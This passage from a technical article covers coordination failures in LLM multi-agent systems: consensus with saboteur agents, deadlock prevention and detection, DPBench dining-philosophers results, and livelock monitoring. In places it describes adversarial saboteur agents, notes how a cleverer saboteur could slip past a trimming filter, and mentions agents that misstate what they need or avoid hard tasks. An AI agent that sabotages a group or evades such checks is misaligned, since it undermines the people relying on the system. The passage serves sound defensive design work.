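| 0 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

A two-thirds vote to stop requires eight of the twelve agents. If four are saboteurs, all eight honest agents must vote to stop, so a single hesitant one can keep the whole group going until time runs out.

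The stopping rule can't explain the collapse with one saboteur, because it allows the honest agents as much disagreement as it does when there is no saboteur. The prompt may have contributed. Under one of its rules, honest agents would win only if "ALL agents" proposed the same value, although another line required this only of the honest ones. An agent that followed the first rule literally would wait for the saboteur to agree, which would give the saboteur a veto.

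### Tests on stronger models

Both Qwen models are small, and stronger models have done much better, though on an easier task. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to agree on either 0 or 1 by exchanging messages with their neighbours in a network. Unlike Berdoz's experiment, this one had only two values, no saboteurs and no vote on when to stop. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 85% of these tasks in the small groups but almost none with 100 agents.

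In *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026) tested a newer model, ChatGPT 5.6-sol, in groups of 36. The agents had 50 rounds to agree on red or blue, and each could see only its neighbours' choices. Each agent earned 20p if the group agreed on its preferred colour and 15p if the group agreed on the other. ChatGPT 5.6-sol reached agreement in 129 of 180 games. In the same six set-ups, six older open models reached agreement in only 2 of 1,080 games.

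Even the stronger model could fail because of how the agents were connected. When Jones and colleagues arranged the agents in nine tight groups of four with few links between them, and allowed no messages, ChatGPT 5.6-sol failed in all 30 games. Following the majority of one's neighbours works well in most networks, but here each group could settle on its own colour, and its members then had little reason to change. When neighbours could exchange messages, the model succeeded in 18 of 30 games, partly because agents used the messages to report what was happening further away. In most set-ups, games that hadn't ended by round 30 were stuck, so a later deadline would rarely have helped. A designer could avoid such stalls by showing every agent the full vote count.

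Agents that agree can still be wrong. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) found that groups of small models sometimes agreed confidently on false claims.

### Filtering out extreme values

Ordinary software around the agents can help more than further discussion. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, gave 15 honest agents a similar task, using an even smaller model with 3 billion parameters. They added a filter from classical work on unreliable computers. If there may be up to B saboteurs, the filter removes the B highest and B lowest numbers sent to an agent and shows the agent only the rest.

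Suppose there are two saboteurs and the numbers are 1, 20, 21, 21, 22, 24 and 49. The filter removes the two lowest (1 and 20) and the two highest (24 and 49), which leaves 21, 21 and 22. This discards two honest numbers, but the saboteurs can't pull the group outside the range of honest proposals, because they can place at most two numbers above or below that range and the filter always removes two from each end.

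With the filter, the agents agreed in nearly 100% of trials. These are the results from ten trials per setting at different temperatures, where a higher temperature makes the model's output more random:

| Temperature | Saboteurs | Agreement without filter | Agreement with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 80% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 4 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 10% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 30% | 100% |
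| 0.7 | 2 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0% | 90% |

With six saboteurs and no filter, the agents never agreed, whether they had 10, 20 or 30 rounds. When the filter was set for six saboteurs but only four, two or none were present, the agents still agreed in all ten trials. Without the filter, they agreed in only 60% of the trials with no saboteurs, so much of its benefit may come from showing a weak model a narrower range of numbers.

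The conditions were favourable. The saboteurs didn't know about the filter and pushed towards the extremes, which it removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer saboteur could evade it by proposing numbers inside the honest range. In theory, a group with B saboteurs can guarantee agreement only if it has at least 3B + 1 members, so 15 honest agents can tolerate at most seven saboteurs. The filter kept working beyond that limit, but only against these unsophisticated saboteurs. The game also ran for a fixed number of rounds, so no agent could stall it by refusing to stop. Any shared number counted as a success, even one that no agent had started with. In a second test, on a network where some agents weren't connected to each other, the agents did well without the filter, and it added little.

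A filter like this suits numbers that no agent should be able to veto, such as an estimate of tomorrow's traffic. A program could take the median of the agents' estimates without any discussion. Applying the filter to approvals would be dangerous. If yes is 1 and no is 0, removing the B lowest votes discards up to B objections, so it takes B + 1 objections to block anything. If the security agent alone warned about a hole that only it can recognise, the filter would discard its vote.

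### What a missing vote should count as

A designer can treat a missing vote as a yes, a no or an abstention, but the effect of an abstention depends on the voting rule. If approval must be unanimous, ignoring the silent agent has the same effect as counting it as a yes. If a proposal needs a fixed number of yes votes, an abstention works like a no. If the rule counts only the votes cast, silent agents can lower the number of yes votes needed. Under a two-thirds rule, five agents need four yes votes, but if two are silent, the other three need only two. Requiring a minimum turnout prevents a few agents from deciding for everyone.

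The right choice depends mainly on whether someone can undo the action before it does harm.

| Situation | A missing vote counts as | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to reverse, such as renting one more machine for an hour | Yes | Software confirms that the agent received the request and was able to answer |
| Reversible and outside the silent agent's special field, such as the order of routine tests | Abstention | Minimum turnout |
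| Irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of customer records | No | No deadline turns silence into consent |
| The agent has voted yes but hasn't learned the decision | Neither | The agent asks the others and keeps its promise |

Suppose 5% of requests for an extra machine are bad, undoing a bad one costs 10 credits, and delaying a good one costs 30. Counting silence as a yes then costs an average of 0.5 credits per request, and counting it as a no costs 28.5. If a bad action instead did 10,000 credits of permanent damage, counting silence as a yes would cost an average of 500. The calculation must use the share of bad requests among those that get no reply. That share could be much higher than the overall rate if an agent with a bad request can keep the reviewer busy until the deadline passes.

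If a release might leak customers' passwords, the security agent's silence should count as a no, because the deployment agent can withdraw the release in a minute but that wouldn't undo the leak.

The agents can approve a temporary measure in advance, such as taking the affected page offline, so that a known security hole isn't left open while the patch waits for a missing vote. The deployment agent can then take that step without the security agent's vote, but the patch still waits for approval.

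Each vote should also name the version of the proposal it applies to. Otherwise, if the security agent's yes to Monday's release arrives late, the software may count it as approval for Tuesday's.

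## Preventing circular waits over shared resources

Agents that agree on what to do can still stall when they need the same files, machines or test environments. A deadlock over resources requires all four conditions that Coffman and colleagues listed: only one agent can use a resource at a time, agents hold one resource while waiting for another, resources can't be taken back from the agents holding them, and the agents form a circle in which each waits for a resource the next one holds. Removing any one condition prevents deadlock, so a designer can choose the easiest one to remove for each resource.

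### Sharing or copying the resource

Agents never have to wait for something they can all use at once. Any number of them can read the same log file, and Coffman and colleagues give read-only programs as another example. If the agents need to change the resource, each can work on its own copy and merge the changes later, as programmers do with code. In *Position*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which a team of agents scored 63.3% with separate working copies and 55.5% without them. A single agent scored 57.2%, so the team did better than one agent only with separate copies.

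When agents work on separate copies of the code, their changes can conflict once merged. Yang and colleagues give the example of one agent writing code that calls a function in a shared file while another agent renames that function. The two edits are in different files, so a line-by-line merge would accept both, and the program would break. Lyu and colleagues add that a model reviewing the merged code usually can't work out what each author intended. They also point out that nobody can make a separate copy of a live database or a running cluster for each agent. Giving each agent its own set of files to change avoids some merges, but the designer has to know in advance which files each agent will need, and agents often discover this only as they work.

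When the resources are interchangeable, providing enough of them also prevents deadlock. If n agents each need up to k units, n(k − 1) + 1 units are enough. In the worst case, every agent holds k − 1 units and needs one more. One unit is still free, so the agent that gets it can finish and return everything it holds. Three agents that each need up to two test environments can deadlock over three environments but not over four.

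### Requesting everything at once

An agent can also ask for everything it needs before it starts and receive all of it or nothing. It then never holds one resource while waiting for another, but it holds some resources long before it uses them. If the deployment agent needs the test environment for three hours and a database for the last ten minutes, it locks the database for three hours.

*TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for managing sandboxes, the isolated workspaces in which agents run commands. A typical sandbox reserves a fixed amount of processing power and memory for the whole task, although most of it sits idle while the model generates its next action. Scheduling each command separately gave 3.8 to 10 times the throughput of strict reservation, without distorting how long the commands took to run.

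Asking for everything at once can also starve an agent with large needs. If it needs five resources and each is free half the time, independently of the others, all five are free only about 3% of the time. Agents with smaller needs may keep taking resources before all five are free. A queue that stops later requests from overtaking earlier ones would prevent this but would leave more resources idle.

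Coffman and colleagues also describe a variant in which an agent that is refused a resource must release any it already holds. Agents then don't have to reserve everything from the start, but two agents may keep releasing and requesting resources at the same moments, which turns a deadlock into a livelock.

Preventing the deadlock on the cluster takes less work if the deployment agent leaves the test environment before it asks for approval. The security agent can then run its check there. The deployment agent may have to install the release again if it needs more tests, but it never holds the environment while it waits for a decision.

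### Taking a resource back

Taking a resource from an agent does little harm when the system can save the resource's state and restore it later. *TideSand* moves a sandbox's memory to disk while its agent waits for the model, and brings it back before the next command. If the running commands need more than the machine has, the system shuts down some sandboxes, restores them from a saved state and reruns their commands later. This is safe for a command that affects only its own sandbox. But if the command has already sent an email, restoring the sandbox doesn't recall the email, and rerunning the command sends a second one.

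Stopping a whole agent is more disruptive. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentCgroup* that an agent killed for using too much memory loses everything it has learned during the task, whereas a small cloud function can run again.

### Acquiring resources in one fixed order

The fourth method is to number all the resources and let an agent request only those numbered higher than any it already holds. This rules out a circle of waiting agents. Suppose agent A₁ waits for resource r₁, which A₂ holds, A₂ waits for r₂, which A₃ holds, and so on until Aₙ waits for rₙ, which A₁ holds. A₂ holds r₁ and has requested r₂, so r₂ has the higher number. The same reasoning applies to each agent up to Aₙ, so r₁ < r₂ < … < rₙ. But A₁ holds rₙ and has requested r₁, so rₙ < r₁, which is a contradiction.

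A designer doesn't need to predict which resources an agent will need, because the program that hands out locks can reject a request that breaks the order. The order is inconvenient for agents that discover a need late. An agent that holds resource 7 and then finds it also needs resource 3 has to release 7, take 3 and request 7 again. Another agent may have changed resource 7 in the meantime, so the first agent must read it again before continuing.

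On the cluster, the designer could number security approval 1 and the test environment 2. The deployment agent then has to get approval before it takes the environment, which leaves the environment free for the security agent's check. However, the security agent will spend time on releases that the deployment agent's own tests would have rejected.

The proof covers only waits for numbered resources. If an agent keeps a database locked while it waits for a colleague to answer a question, the answer has no number, so this wait can complete a circle. A fixed order doesn't prevent starvation either, because an agent can keep losing the same resource to faster agents.

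### The banker's algorithm

Dijkstra proposed a more flexible method in *Cooperating sequential processes*, where he called deadlock the "deadly embrace". His banker's algorithm lets agents request resources in any order, but each must state in advance the most it could need. The system grants a request only if all the agents could still finish, one after another, even if each asked for its maximum.

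Suppose the cluster has ten identical machines, and three of them are free:

| Agent | Stated maximum | Holds now | May still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Security | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Cost | 8 | 2 | 6 |

To check whether this situation is safe, the program looks for an agent whose remaining need fits within the free machines. The security agent needs at most three more, so it can finish and return all five of its machines. That leaves five free, enough for the deployment agent to finish and return seven. Eight are then free, enough for the cost agent, which needs at most six. All three can finish, so the situation is safe.

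If the deployment agent now asks for one more machine, the program makes it wait. Granting the request would leave two machines free, while the deployment and security agents might each still need three and the cost agent six, so none of them would be certain to finish. Deadlock might not follow, because the agents might never ask for their maximum, but the program could no longer rule it out. If the security agent asks for one machine instead, the program grants it. That leaves two machines free, which is the most the security agent could still need, and the others can finish after it as before.

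The guarantee holds only if no agent needs more than its stated maximum. Suppose the security agent could need six machines instead of the five it stated. In the situation in the table, it might then need four more, the deployment agent four and the cost agent six, with only three free. A situation the program classifies as safe can therefore end in deadlock because one maximum was too low by a single machine. If every agent instead states a maximum of ten as a precaution, the program lets only one agent hold machines at a time.

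Agents driven by language models are poor at stating such limits because they decide what to do as they go. Zheng and colleagues measured coding agents on 144 tasks and found that peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB, and in the most extreme task was 15.4 times the average. Three runs of one task took 222, 259 and 402 seconds and produced three different solutions.

There is similar evidence about tokens, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. *TokenCast* (2026) cites a finding that token use can vary up to 30-fold between runs of the same task. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) had eight models predict their token use before starting a coding task. The correlation between predicted and actual use never exceeded 0.39, and the models consistently underestimated. Token use isn't the same as demand for machines, but if an agent underestimated its need for machines in the same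 way, the banker's algorithm could not guarantee that deadlock would be avoided.

A designer can impose a maximum instead of asking for one. This works well for test environments, since a designer can build each task to use only one, but badly for memory. Zheng and colleagues calculate that reserving enough for an agent's peak wastes over 90% of the memory, while a limit near the average can kill the agent partway through its work. Agents may still be able to give useful estimates for individual commands. *AgentCgroup* uses such estimates as part of its memory control, and in a preliminary test it reduced the slowest response times of high-priority work by 29%.

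The algorithm also assumes that every agent eventually finishes and returns what it borrowed. An agent stuck in a loop breaks this assumption even if its stated maximum was correct.

### Five agents and five forks

*DPBench*, by Hasan and BusiReddyGari, tests how often language models deadlock when nothing prevents it. Copies of one model play the dining philosophers puzzle, in which an agent can eat only while it holds both of the forks it shares with its neighbours. At each of up to 30 steps, an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds or wait. It can see whether its two forks are free but not what is happening elsewhere at the table. After an agent eats, the software returns both of its forks to the table.

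The agents either chose their moves simultaneously or took turns, with each seeing the result of the moves before it. These are the deadlock rates for five agents that couldn't send messages, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Model | Simultaneous moves | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 13.3% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
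| Grok 4.1 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |

With simultaneous moves, every model deadlocked more often than a program that chose its moves at random. The difference is much too large to be due to chance for Gemini, but it could be due to chance for GPT-5.2, because the intervals overlap widely. GPT-5.2 also served about 50% more meals per step than the random program.

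Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried several changes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, still with simultaneous moves:

| Change | Trials | Deadlock | Meals per step, whole table |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| Prompt without the goal of coordinating | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
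| Five rounds of messages before each move | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
| Prompt to predict what neighbours will do | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Prompt to delay at random | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt with a fixed order for taking forks | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 30 | 10% | 1.11 |

One round of messages didn't help because each agent sent its message along with its move, so its neighbours read it only after the move had taken effect. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok also often failed to do what they had announced. With three rounds before each move, agents could change their plans in response to one another, but this took four to five times as many model calls. The fixed order and the random delays required only an extra paragraph in the prompt.

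The fixed order produced the most meals at a table of five but shared them least evenly. Even-numbered agents took the right fork first and odd-numbered agents the left. When two agents wanted the same fork, the lower-numbered one got it. The table served 22 meals in 30 steps, with a fairness score of 0.409, where 1 means equal shares. Working through the rules by hand gives agents 0 to 4 totals of 6, 0, 10, 0 and 6 meals, which reproduces both figures. The rule prevented deadlock, but if those totals match the actual run, agents 1 and 3 never ate. A designer would also need to give contested forks to the agent that has waited longest.

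### Why identical reasoning locks the table

In a transcript of a game with three GPT-5.2 agents, each agent saw two free forks, decided that a consistent order would avoid trouble, and took the right fork. They deadlocked because each then held one fork and needed the one its neighbour had just taken. Taking the right fork first doesn't put the forks in a single shared order, because one agent's right fork is its neighbour's left.

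Agents that make similar choices are more likely to deadlock. Suppose each of N agents independently takes its left fork first with probability q and its right fork otherwise. They deadlock on the first move if they all choose the same side, which has probability qᴺ + (1 − q)ᴺ. With five agents, this is 59% when q is 0.9 and 6% when q is 0.5. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the experiment.

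The formula describes only the first move and can't explain all of the results. For five Gemini agents to deadlock 90% of the time, q would have to be about 0.98. Ten agents with the same q would deadlock 81% of the time, but they did so in 10% of trials. Either Gemini's choices depended on more than a fixed preference for one side, or many of the deadlocks developed later in the game. It is therefore unsafe to assume from the formula that larger groups are less likely to deadlock. Each agent at a larger table also still has only two neighbours, whereas adding agents to a cluster usually means that more of them compete for the same resource.

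### What counts as a deadlock

The agents in *DPBench* could release a fork at any time, so a table where everyone holds one fork isn't a deadlock in the strict sense. The software ends the game as soon as this happens, so the results measure how often agents reach that state, but not whether they would have got out of it. Some agents might have released their forks a step later. If they had all done so at once and then reached for the same side again, the result would have been a livelock.

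The software also counted a long period without progress as a deadlock, which explains why Claude Opus 4.5 did so badly when the agents took turns. In the games it lost, its agents spent about 36% of their moves waiting and many of the rest reaching for forks they couldn't get, and they never released a fork. This may call for a different fix from a circular wait that forms in one move, since a prompt that discourages waiting might be enough.

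### How many clean trials are enough

Zero deadlocks in 20 trials is weak evidence that deadlocks are rare. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's confidence interval includes true deadlock rates of up to 16%. At the upper end, a cluster where agents compete for resources 100 times a day could have 16 deadlocks a day.

A tester needs about 300 trials without a deadlock to support a claim that the deadlock rate is below 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 299 trials in a row without a deadlock would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. If one deadlock occurs during testing, the tester needs about 470 trials in total.

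The trials also have to differ from one another. All 20 trials of the fixed order produced exactly the same throughput and fairness, so they may have been one game repeated 20 times. They are still useful evidence that the model follows the rule, since the agents made about 3,000 moves in those games. A circle provably cannot form if every agent obeys the rule, so the tests only have to show that the agents obey it. Enforcing the order in the software that hands out resources would remove any doubt about that. Free discussion has no such proof, so a designer who relies on it needs the full 300 trials, run under the conditions the agents will face in practice.

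### Results on later models

Newer models still deadlock, although the only follow-up study changed the game too much for a direct comparison. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), five agents took turns in a shuffled order for five rounds. Each agent could see which neighbour held a fork and was warned in the prompt that nobody would eat if every agent held one. Each model played 30 games.

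| Model | Deadlock | Average meals per game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.3% | 1.4 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 16.7% | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 86.7% | 0.5 |

GPT-5.4 deadlocked in more than half of its games, even though its agents took turns and could see who held the forks they needed. In the earlier study, GPT-5.2 never deadlocked when five agents took turns, but the two studies used different prompts and rules, which may explain the difference.

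Mistral-Small rarely deadlocked, but its agents never ate. The scoring formula still gave it 0.827, close to Claude's 0.866, because most of the score came from avoiding deadlock. After the researchers trained Qwen3-14B on this score, it deadlocked in 90% of games and ate even less than before, though the change in its score was small enough to be chance. Designers should measure completed work as well as deadlocks, because otherwise a system that does nothing will look like one of the safest.

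### A shared file with twenty agents

Cursor's engineers found that locks can ruin a system even without a circular wait. Before they built the team of agents that wrote the experimental browser, they tried a design in which all agents had equal roles and coordinated through one shared file. Lin describes how each agent checked the file to see what the others were doing, chose a task and recorded its choice. A lock was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

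Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of one to three agents and spent most of their time waiting for the lock. Agents held it too long or didn't release it. Lin adds that some failed while holding it, tried to acquire it when they already had it, or changed the file without it. More detailed prompts didn't solve the problem. The engineers also gave the agents a tool for waiting until another agent finished, but the agents rarely used it.

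If each agent needs the lock for a fraction s of its working time, a group of any size can do no more work than 1/s agents would do without waiting. The limit is three agents' worth of work if each needs the lock a third of the time, and 100 if each needs it for one second in every hundred. A program should therefore take the lock, write the agent's change and release the lock immediately, so that no agent holds it while the model is running.

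The engineers then replaced the lock with a rule that any agent could read the file freely, but a write would fail if the file had changed since that agent last read it. Lin calls this simpler and more robust. No agent can block the others by forgetting to release a lock, and a write fails only if another has succeeded. But a slow agent can still starve. If other agents change the file once a minute on average, at random moments, an agent that thinks for five minutes between reading and writing succeeds less than 1% of the time. Splitting the file into one record per task would help, because a write would then fail only if another agent had changed the same record.

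This change reduced the time lost to waiting, but the agents still made little progress because of problems that no locking rule could have fixed. They avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the project as a whole.

Separating the roles helped more. Planning agents divided the project into tasks, and each worker took one task and finished it without talking to other workers. In the final design, each worker also had its own copy of the code. After the engineers removed the integrator, hundreds of workers could add their changes to the same branch with few conflicts. Workers with their own copies didn't need exclusive use of shared code while they worked, and they didn't have to negotiate over who did what because the planners had divided up the project. The engineers changed several things in quick succession, so we can't tell from their account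 how much each change helped.

Some locks remain inside the tools that agents use. Git, which tracks versions of code, and Cargo, which builds Rust programs, use shared locks that cause little trouble for one programmer but can hold up hundreds of agents on the same machine. Agents don't mention these locks in their plans, so a designer has to look for them by timing the tools under full load.

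## Detecting a stall while the system runs

Designers can only prevent the stalls they foresee, so a running system also needs a monitor that detects when agents have stopped making progress. No single alarm catches every kind of stall, because deadlocked agents stop acting, livelocked agents stay busy, and a starved agent waits while the others finish their work.

### Drawing the wait-for graph

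Suppose a deadlock on the cluster involves all three agents. The deployment agent holds the test environment and waits for the security agent's approval. The security agent needs a paid scan and waits for the cost agent to approve the expense. The cost agent waits for the test environment, because it wants to measure what the release costs to run before it approves more spending. The arrows in the wait-for graph then form a circle:

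deployment → security → cost → deployment

A program can find this circle by following the arrows until it returns to an agent it has already visited. It should also look for stuck agents outside the circle. A documentation agent waiting for the deployment agent to finish the release is stuck too, although no agent is waiting for it. Knapp (1987) points out in *Deadlock Detection in Distributed Databases* that a program that searches only for circles might never report such an agent.

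A circle proves a deadlock only if every agent in it needs all the things it is waiting for. Suppose either the cost agent or a finance manager could approve the scan. The graph then has another arrow, from the security agent to the manager. The circle is still there, but the manager isn't waiting for anyone and may approve the scan at any moment. If the security agent needed both approvals, the manager's alone would not break the deadlock.

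When a waiting agent needs only one of several answers, the sign of a deadlock is a knot, a group of waiting agents in which each can reach all the others by following arrows and no arrow leads out. While the manager is free, the three agents don't form a knot, because one arrow leads out to the manager. If the manager refused to look at expenses until the release was finished, an arrow would lead from the manager to the deployment agent, and all four would form a knot.

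Some requirements fit neither case, such as approval from any two of three reviewers. Knapp knew of no familiar shape in the graph that identifies a deadlock when agents combine "all of these" with "any of these". But a program that has the whole graph can find the deadlocked agents by elimination. It marks every agent that isn't waiting, then keeps marking waiting agents whose needs the marked agents can meet. When it can mark no more, the agents left unmarked are deadlocked. If the security agent needs only one of its two approvals, the program marks the manager, then the security, deployment and cost agents, so no agent is deadlocked. If the security agent needs both, the program marks only the manager, and the other three are deadlocked.

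### Following the arrows across several machines

Agents that belong to different companies may have no shared program that can see the whole graph. Chandy, Misra and Haas (1983), in *Distributed Deadlock Detection*, showed how to find a circle with short messages called probes. Each agent has a controller, an ordinary program that keeps track of what its own agent is waiting for. A probe carries three names: the agent that may be deadlocked, the sender and the receiver. On the cluster, the search goes like this:

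1. The deployment agent has been waiting for some time, so its controller sends the probe (deployment, deployment, security) to the security agent's controller.
2. The security agent's controller checks that its agent is also waiting, that it hasn't already answered the deployment agent's request, and that no earlier probe about the deployment agent has arrived. It then records that the deployment agent depends on the security agent, and sends (deployment, security, cost).
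3. The cost agent's controller makes the same checks and sends (deployment, cost, deployment).
4. The deployment agent's controller makes the checks too, and sees that the probe's first and last names match. The deployment agent is waiting for itself, so the controller declares a deadlock.

If the security agent had been running a scan instead of waiting, its controller would have discarded the probe and the search would have ended there. Whenever an agent resumes work, its controller erases its record of which other agents depend on that agent.

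A search needs at most one probe in each direction between any two agents that communicate, so 20 agents that all talk to one another would send at most 380 probes. Most searches should need far fewer. Knapp cites evidence that over 90% of circles in typical database applications involve only two transactions, though agents that hold many locks for a long time could form longer ones.

If the documentation agent started a search, it would not find the deadlock. Its probe would go round the circle once and stop at the deployment agent's controller, which would already have recorded the dependence. An agent in the circle has to start the search and then tell the others, so every controller should start a search when its agent has waited too long.

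Chandy and colleagues use a different exchange when an agent needs help from only one of several others. The waiting agent's controller sends a query to everyone who could help. If a recipient is also waiting, its controller passes the query on and replies only after it has received replies to all the queries it sent. If the recipient is working, its controller doesn't reply. Suppose the finance manager can also approve the scan. The security agent's query to the cost agent goes round the circle and gets a reply, but its query to the manager doesn't. The security agent's controller has received only one of two replies, so it doesn't declare a deadlock.

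Chandy and colleagues prove that these methods find every real deadlock and report no false ones. The proof assumes that messages arrive intact and in order, and that each controller has a correct list of waits. If an agent crashes, something else must pass on its probes. The methods treat any running agent as one that may still answer, because no program can determine in general whether another program will ever finish. An agent stuck in an endless loop therefore looks like a working one, and the agents waiting for it appear to be waiting normally.

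### False alarms from old information

A central monitor can report a deadlock that never existed if it combines reports from different moments. Suppose the deployment agent's machine reports at 10:00 that its agent is waiting for security approval. At 10:01 the security agent approves the release, and the deployment agent resumes its tests. At 10:02 the security agent asks for the test environment to check another release, and its machine reports that wait. If the monitor still has the 10:00 report, it will show the two agents waiting for each other, although the deployment agent is working normally.

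Database researchers made this mistake repeatedly. Knapp describes a family of methods in which each site sends its part of the graph to its neighbours. Several of these methods missed real deadlocks or reported false ones, despite their inventors' published proofs that they worked. Florida State University's *Lecture #9* attributes false alarms in one of them, Obermarck's algorithm, to different sites recording their waits at different times.

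A monitor can avoid most false alarms by checking twice, provided each request has its own number. When the monitor finds a circle of waiting agents, it asks both agents in each wait whether the same numbered request is still unanswered. If every request is still unanswered, all the waits lasted from the first round of reports to the second, so they existed at the same time. In the example, the security agent would reply that it had answered the request at 10:01.

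Even this check can't rule out every false alarm. Knapp notes that no method can if participants may abandon their work without warning. An agent could confirm that it was waiting and give up a second later, breaking the circle before anyone intervened. Language-model agents may do this often, so an engineer should check the circle again immediately before cancelling anything.

### Choosing a time limit

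Many systems don't build a graph and instead treat any wait beyond a time limit as a stall. This is simple, but a good limit is hard to choose when an agent's normal steps take minutes. Suppose the agents wait for one another 500 times a day and a healthy wait lasts four minutes on average. If the lengths of healthy waits are exponentially distributed, a healthy wait exceeds T minutes with probability e^(−T/4).

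| Time limit | Healthy waits that exceed it | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8.2% | 41 |
| 20 minutes | 0.67% | 3.4 |
| 30 minutes | 0.06% | 0.3 |

If the cluster has one real deadlock a day, nearly all the alarms are false with a ten-minute limit. With a 30-minute limit most are real, but every deadlock lasts at least half an hour. Real waits probably include more very long ones than this distribution predicts, so a designer should measure them. Each kind of wait should also have its own limit, since an expense approval might normally take a minute and a full security scan an hour.

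The length of the time limit matters less if reaching it only starts a check. Chandy and colleagues suggest searching for deadlock only after a process has been idle for a set time, to reduce the number of messages. If the limit is too short, the system sends some unnecessary probes, whereas automatic cancellation would destroy good work.

Designers still need some time limits. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents a language for describing workflows in which agents provably can't deadlock, even when a model writes the workflow during the run. The guarantee doesn't yet cover a model call that never returns. The graph doesn't reveal this kind of stall either, because the agent that made the call appears to be working.

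### Recording waits that agents mention only in prose

A wait-for graph is only as good as its list of waits. A message such as "will proceed once security is happy" adds no arrow to the graph, so the software should require an agent to fill in a record whenever it starts to wait:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Who is waiting | Deployment agent |
| Who can end the wait | Security agent or on-call engineer; either one is enough |
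| What it needs | A verdict on version 3 of the release |
| Why it needs this | No release may go live without a security review |
| What it holds meanwhile | The test environment |
| When the wait began, and when to check on it | 10:04; 10:45 |

The reason matters because freeing the test environment will help if the security agent needs it to reach a verdict, but not if the agent has already refused. The monitor uses the field recording whether one answer is enough to decide whether to look for a circle or a knot.

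The game-playing system from You and colleagues uses such records. When an agent reaches a declared wait, the software pauses only that agent. It searches the graph for a circle at every frame of the game and requests a new plan from the coordinating model if it finds one. Agents in an office could check much less often, since their waits change over minutes rather than fractions of a second.

Software can create some records automatically. The tool that sends a request can record a wait, and the lock manager already tracks who holds each lock. Software can also ask any agent that has been quiet for several minutes, with no recorded wait, what it is doing. None of this catches an agent that misstates what it needs, and Chandy and colleagues warn that detection may fail if a process has an incorrect list of the processes it is waiting for.

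A recorded wait also helps with the opposite problem, an agent that carries on when it should be waiting. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists "filing with a request outstanding" among the failures of agents that keep separate private information. If the software has a record of the open request, it can refuse the agent's work until somebody answers or cancels the request.

The graph needs to include people too. Suppose the deployment agent asks an engineer to confirm a database change, but the engineer needs the agent's test report before deciding, and the agent plans to send it after the change. A graph of only agents would show no circle, and each side may think the other is being slow. If the request form offers "yes", "no" and "I need something first", the third answer would reveal the missing arrow from the engineer to the agent. When to check on the wait should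 also depend on the engineer's working hours, because a request sent at 6 p.m. on Friday can reasonably go unanswered for 63 hours.

### Why a livelock escapes ordinary step limits

The wait-for graph can't reveal a livelock, because the agents answer every message. In the dispute over logging, the deployment agent keeps changing the release to satisfy whichever agent objected last:

| Round | Logging | Objection | Open objections |
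|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Security: no record of requests | 1 |
| 2 | On | Cost: storage over budget | 1 |
| 3 | Off | Security: no record of requests | 1 |
| 4 | On | Cost: storage over budget | 1 |

A common safeguard is to limit how many steps an agent may take on a task. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 50 as an example. This limit may never stop the dispute, because the software may treat each new objection as a new task and restart the count. Each agent then finishes its task in a few steps, while the group continues indefinitely. The three agents have to share one count that covers the whole dispute.

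A repeated step by one agent doesn't prove a livelock either. *Practical Livelock Analysis in Parameterized Unidirectional Rings* (Farahat, 2026) defines a livelock as a run in which the whole system keeps returning to the same state. A cycle in one process's steps is necessary for this but not sufficient. For example, a deployment agent that installs, tests and removes a hundred releases in turn repeats the same steps each time, but the queue keeps getting shorter.

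Farahat studies simple processes arranged in a ring, each of which follows fixed rules and sees only its neighbour. Earlier researchers proved that, even for processes this simple, no program can always determine whether a set of rules allows a livelock in a ring of some size. But the problem is often manageable in practice. Farahat's method gave a definite answer for all 4,349 sets of rules it was tried on. Language models don't follow such rules, so a monitor has to watch what they do.

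### Comparing states, words and objections

The monitor can save a short fingerprint of the shared state after every round and look for repeats. On the cluster, the state might consist of the release's settings and the list of open objections. Round 3 of the dispute has the same fingerprint as round 1. If the agents followed fixed rules and the fingerprint covered everything that affected them, one repeat would prove that they would repeat the cycle forever. But language models' output is partly random, and their conversation history is longer by round 3, so they might still break the cycle. Raising an alarm only on the third visit to the same state would give them a chance to do so.

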